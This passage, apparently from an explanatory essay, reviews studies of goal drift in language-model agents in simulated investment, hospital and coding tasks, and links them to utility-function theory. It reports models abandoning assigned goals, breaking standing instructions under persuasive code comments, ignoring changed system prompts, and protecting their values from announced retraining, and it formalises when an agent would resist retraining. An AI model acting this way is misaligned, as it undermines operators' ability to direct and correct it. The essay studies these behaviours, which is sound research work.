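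Over 30 trading quarters, the models then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told them to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of a model's budget put into the right stocks fell below its share without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. When the prompt added that this was the model's only goal, drift fell significantly in every case.

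In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its goal after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). It drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some of its old stocks. The other models also tended to be worse at selling stocks that didn't fit the goal than at buying ones that did.

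To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit phase with a long message that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that models tend to copy the pattern of their earlier responses, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the drifting models were repeating earlier actions when their plan required different ones.

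#### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, all of the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted from its goal, several continued the drift.

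Menon and colleagues also tried changing the goal openly. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. In a separate test, they kept the system prompt and added a user message asking for the opposite goal.

| Model | Taking over a drifted portfolio | After the system prompt changed | When the user contradicted the system prompt |
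|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt every time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Continued some of the drift | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
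| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it imperfectly | Mostly adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt more often than the standard version |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Came closest to the GPT models |

The models that kept the old goal were not necessarily protecting it. Qwen3-235B kept the old goal but also adopted another model's drift, which an agent protecting its goal would not do. In both cases it continued the behavior shown in the preceding text. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether models that kept the old goal failed to notice the new instructions or chose to ignore them.

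The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to prioritize insured patients despite pressure to prioritize by medical need. Most returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task was simpler, but the models' existing tendencies or the shorter simulations may also have mattered. The researchers ran each test only five or ten times.

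#### Instructions against learned values

A goal in a prompt may conflict with values that a model acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, using GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each model carried out 12 programming tasks under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as an instruction to keep full user records for their usefulness instead of anonymising them. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value.

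GPT-5 mini almost always broke the instruction to keep full records when comments argued for privacy, and almost never did without such comments. When it was told to favour efficiency over security and then saw comments about security, it broke the instruction in every run by the ninth task. Comments that argued against privacy or security had little effect. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in two of the three conflicts but almost no drift in the conflict between efficiency and security. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy.

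For GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, this is what one would expect if the instruction were a weak goal and the learned value a strong one. But a model could also break the instruction without any change of goal. One of the comments says that outside auditors have found a critical privacy problem and that anonymising the data is now mandatory. A programmer who only wanted to do what her employer wanted might reasonably treat this as evidence of her employer's wishes, as the gardener would if a neighbour told her that her employer now wanted vegetables. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because comments from supposed colleagues on the other side persuaded GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 much less. Saebo and colleagues also caution that their codebases were small, the forced choices were somewhat contrived, and they did little to isolate the causes of the drift.

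### What behaviour can show about a utility function

These experiments do not test Theorem 16 directly, because a goal in a prompt need not be a model's utility function. A model that drifts from its prompt might be maximising a different utility function perfectly well. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can always define a function that rewards the agent for whatever it does. Under that function, even an erratic model never changes its goal. The claim that a system maximises expected utility has content only if the function is simple and stable enough to predict choices beyond those used to construct it.

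The utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues pass this test for further choices between described outcomes. There is also some evidence that the utilities reflect something inside the models, because Mazeika and colleagues could estimate them from a model's internal activity while it processed an outcome, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. But a model can represent how good an outcome is without using that information to plan, just as a person can know which of two paintings critics rank higher without caring which one survives.

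Arike and colleagues note that some models have acted to protect their values from announced retraining without being instructed to. This shows that a model can connect a coming change in its training with its own later behaviour and act on this, which is evidence against the view that every current system is too short-sighted for the argument to apply. It is much weaker evidence that the model has one utility function covering everything it does, because the model might have learned to defend a few particular values, or to imitate the AI systems in the stories and essays it was trained on.

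These explanations predict different behaviour in other cases. If retraining has probability $p$, and would lower the value of the agent's future from $V_{\text{keep}}$ to $V_{\text{change}}$ by its present utility function, a realistic agent will give up as much as

$$p\,\big(V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{change}}\big)$$

to prevent it. It should resist a likely change more than an unlikely one and a severe change more than a mild one, and it should not resist a change that would leave its later actions as good as before. It should also protect trivial goals in proportion to how much it cares about them. A model that had only learned to defend its honesty, say, might resist any mention of retraining that threatened it, however unlikely, and readily accept the loss of everything else. The corrigibility score is a step towards such a test because it compares mild reversals with severe ones, but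 the models only had to choose between descriptions and gave up nothing to avoid a change.
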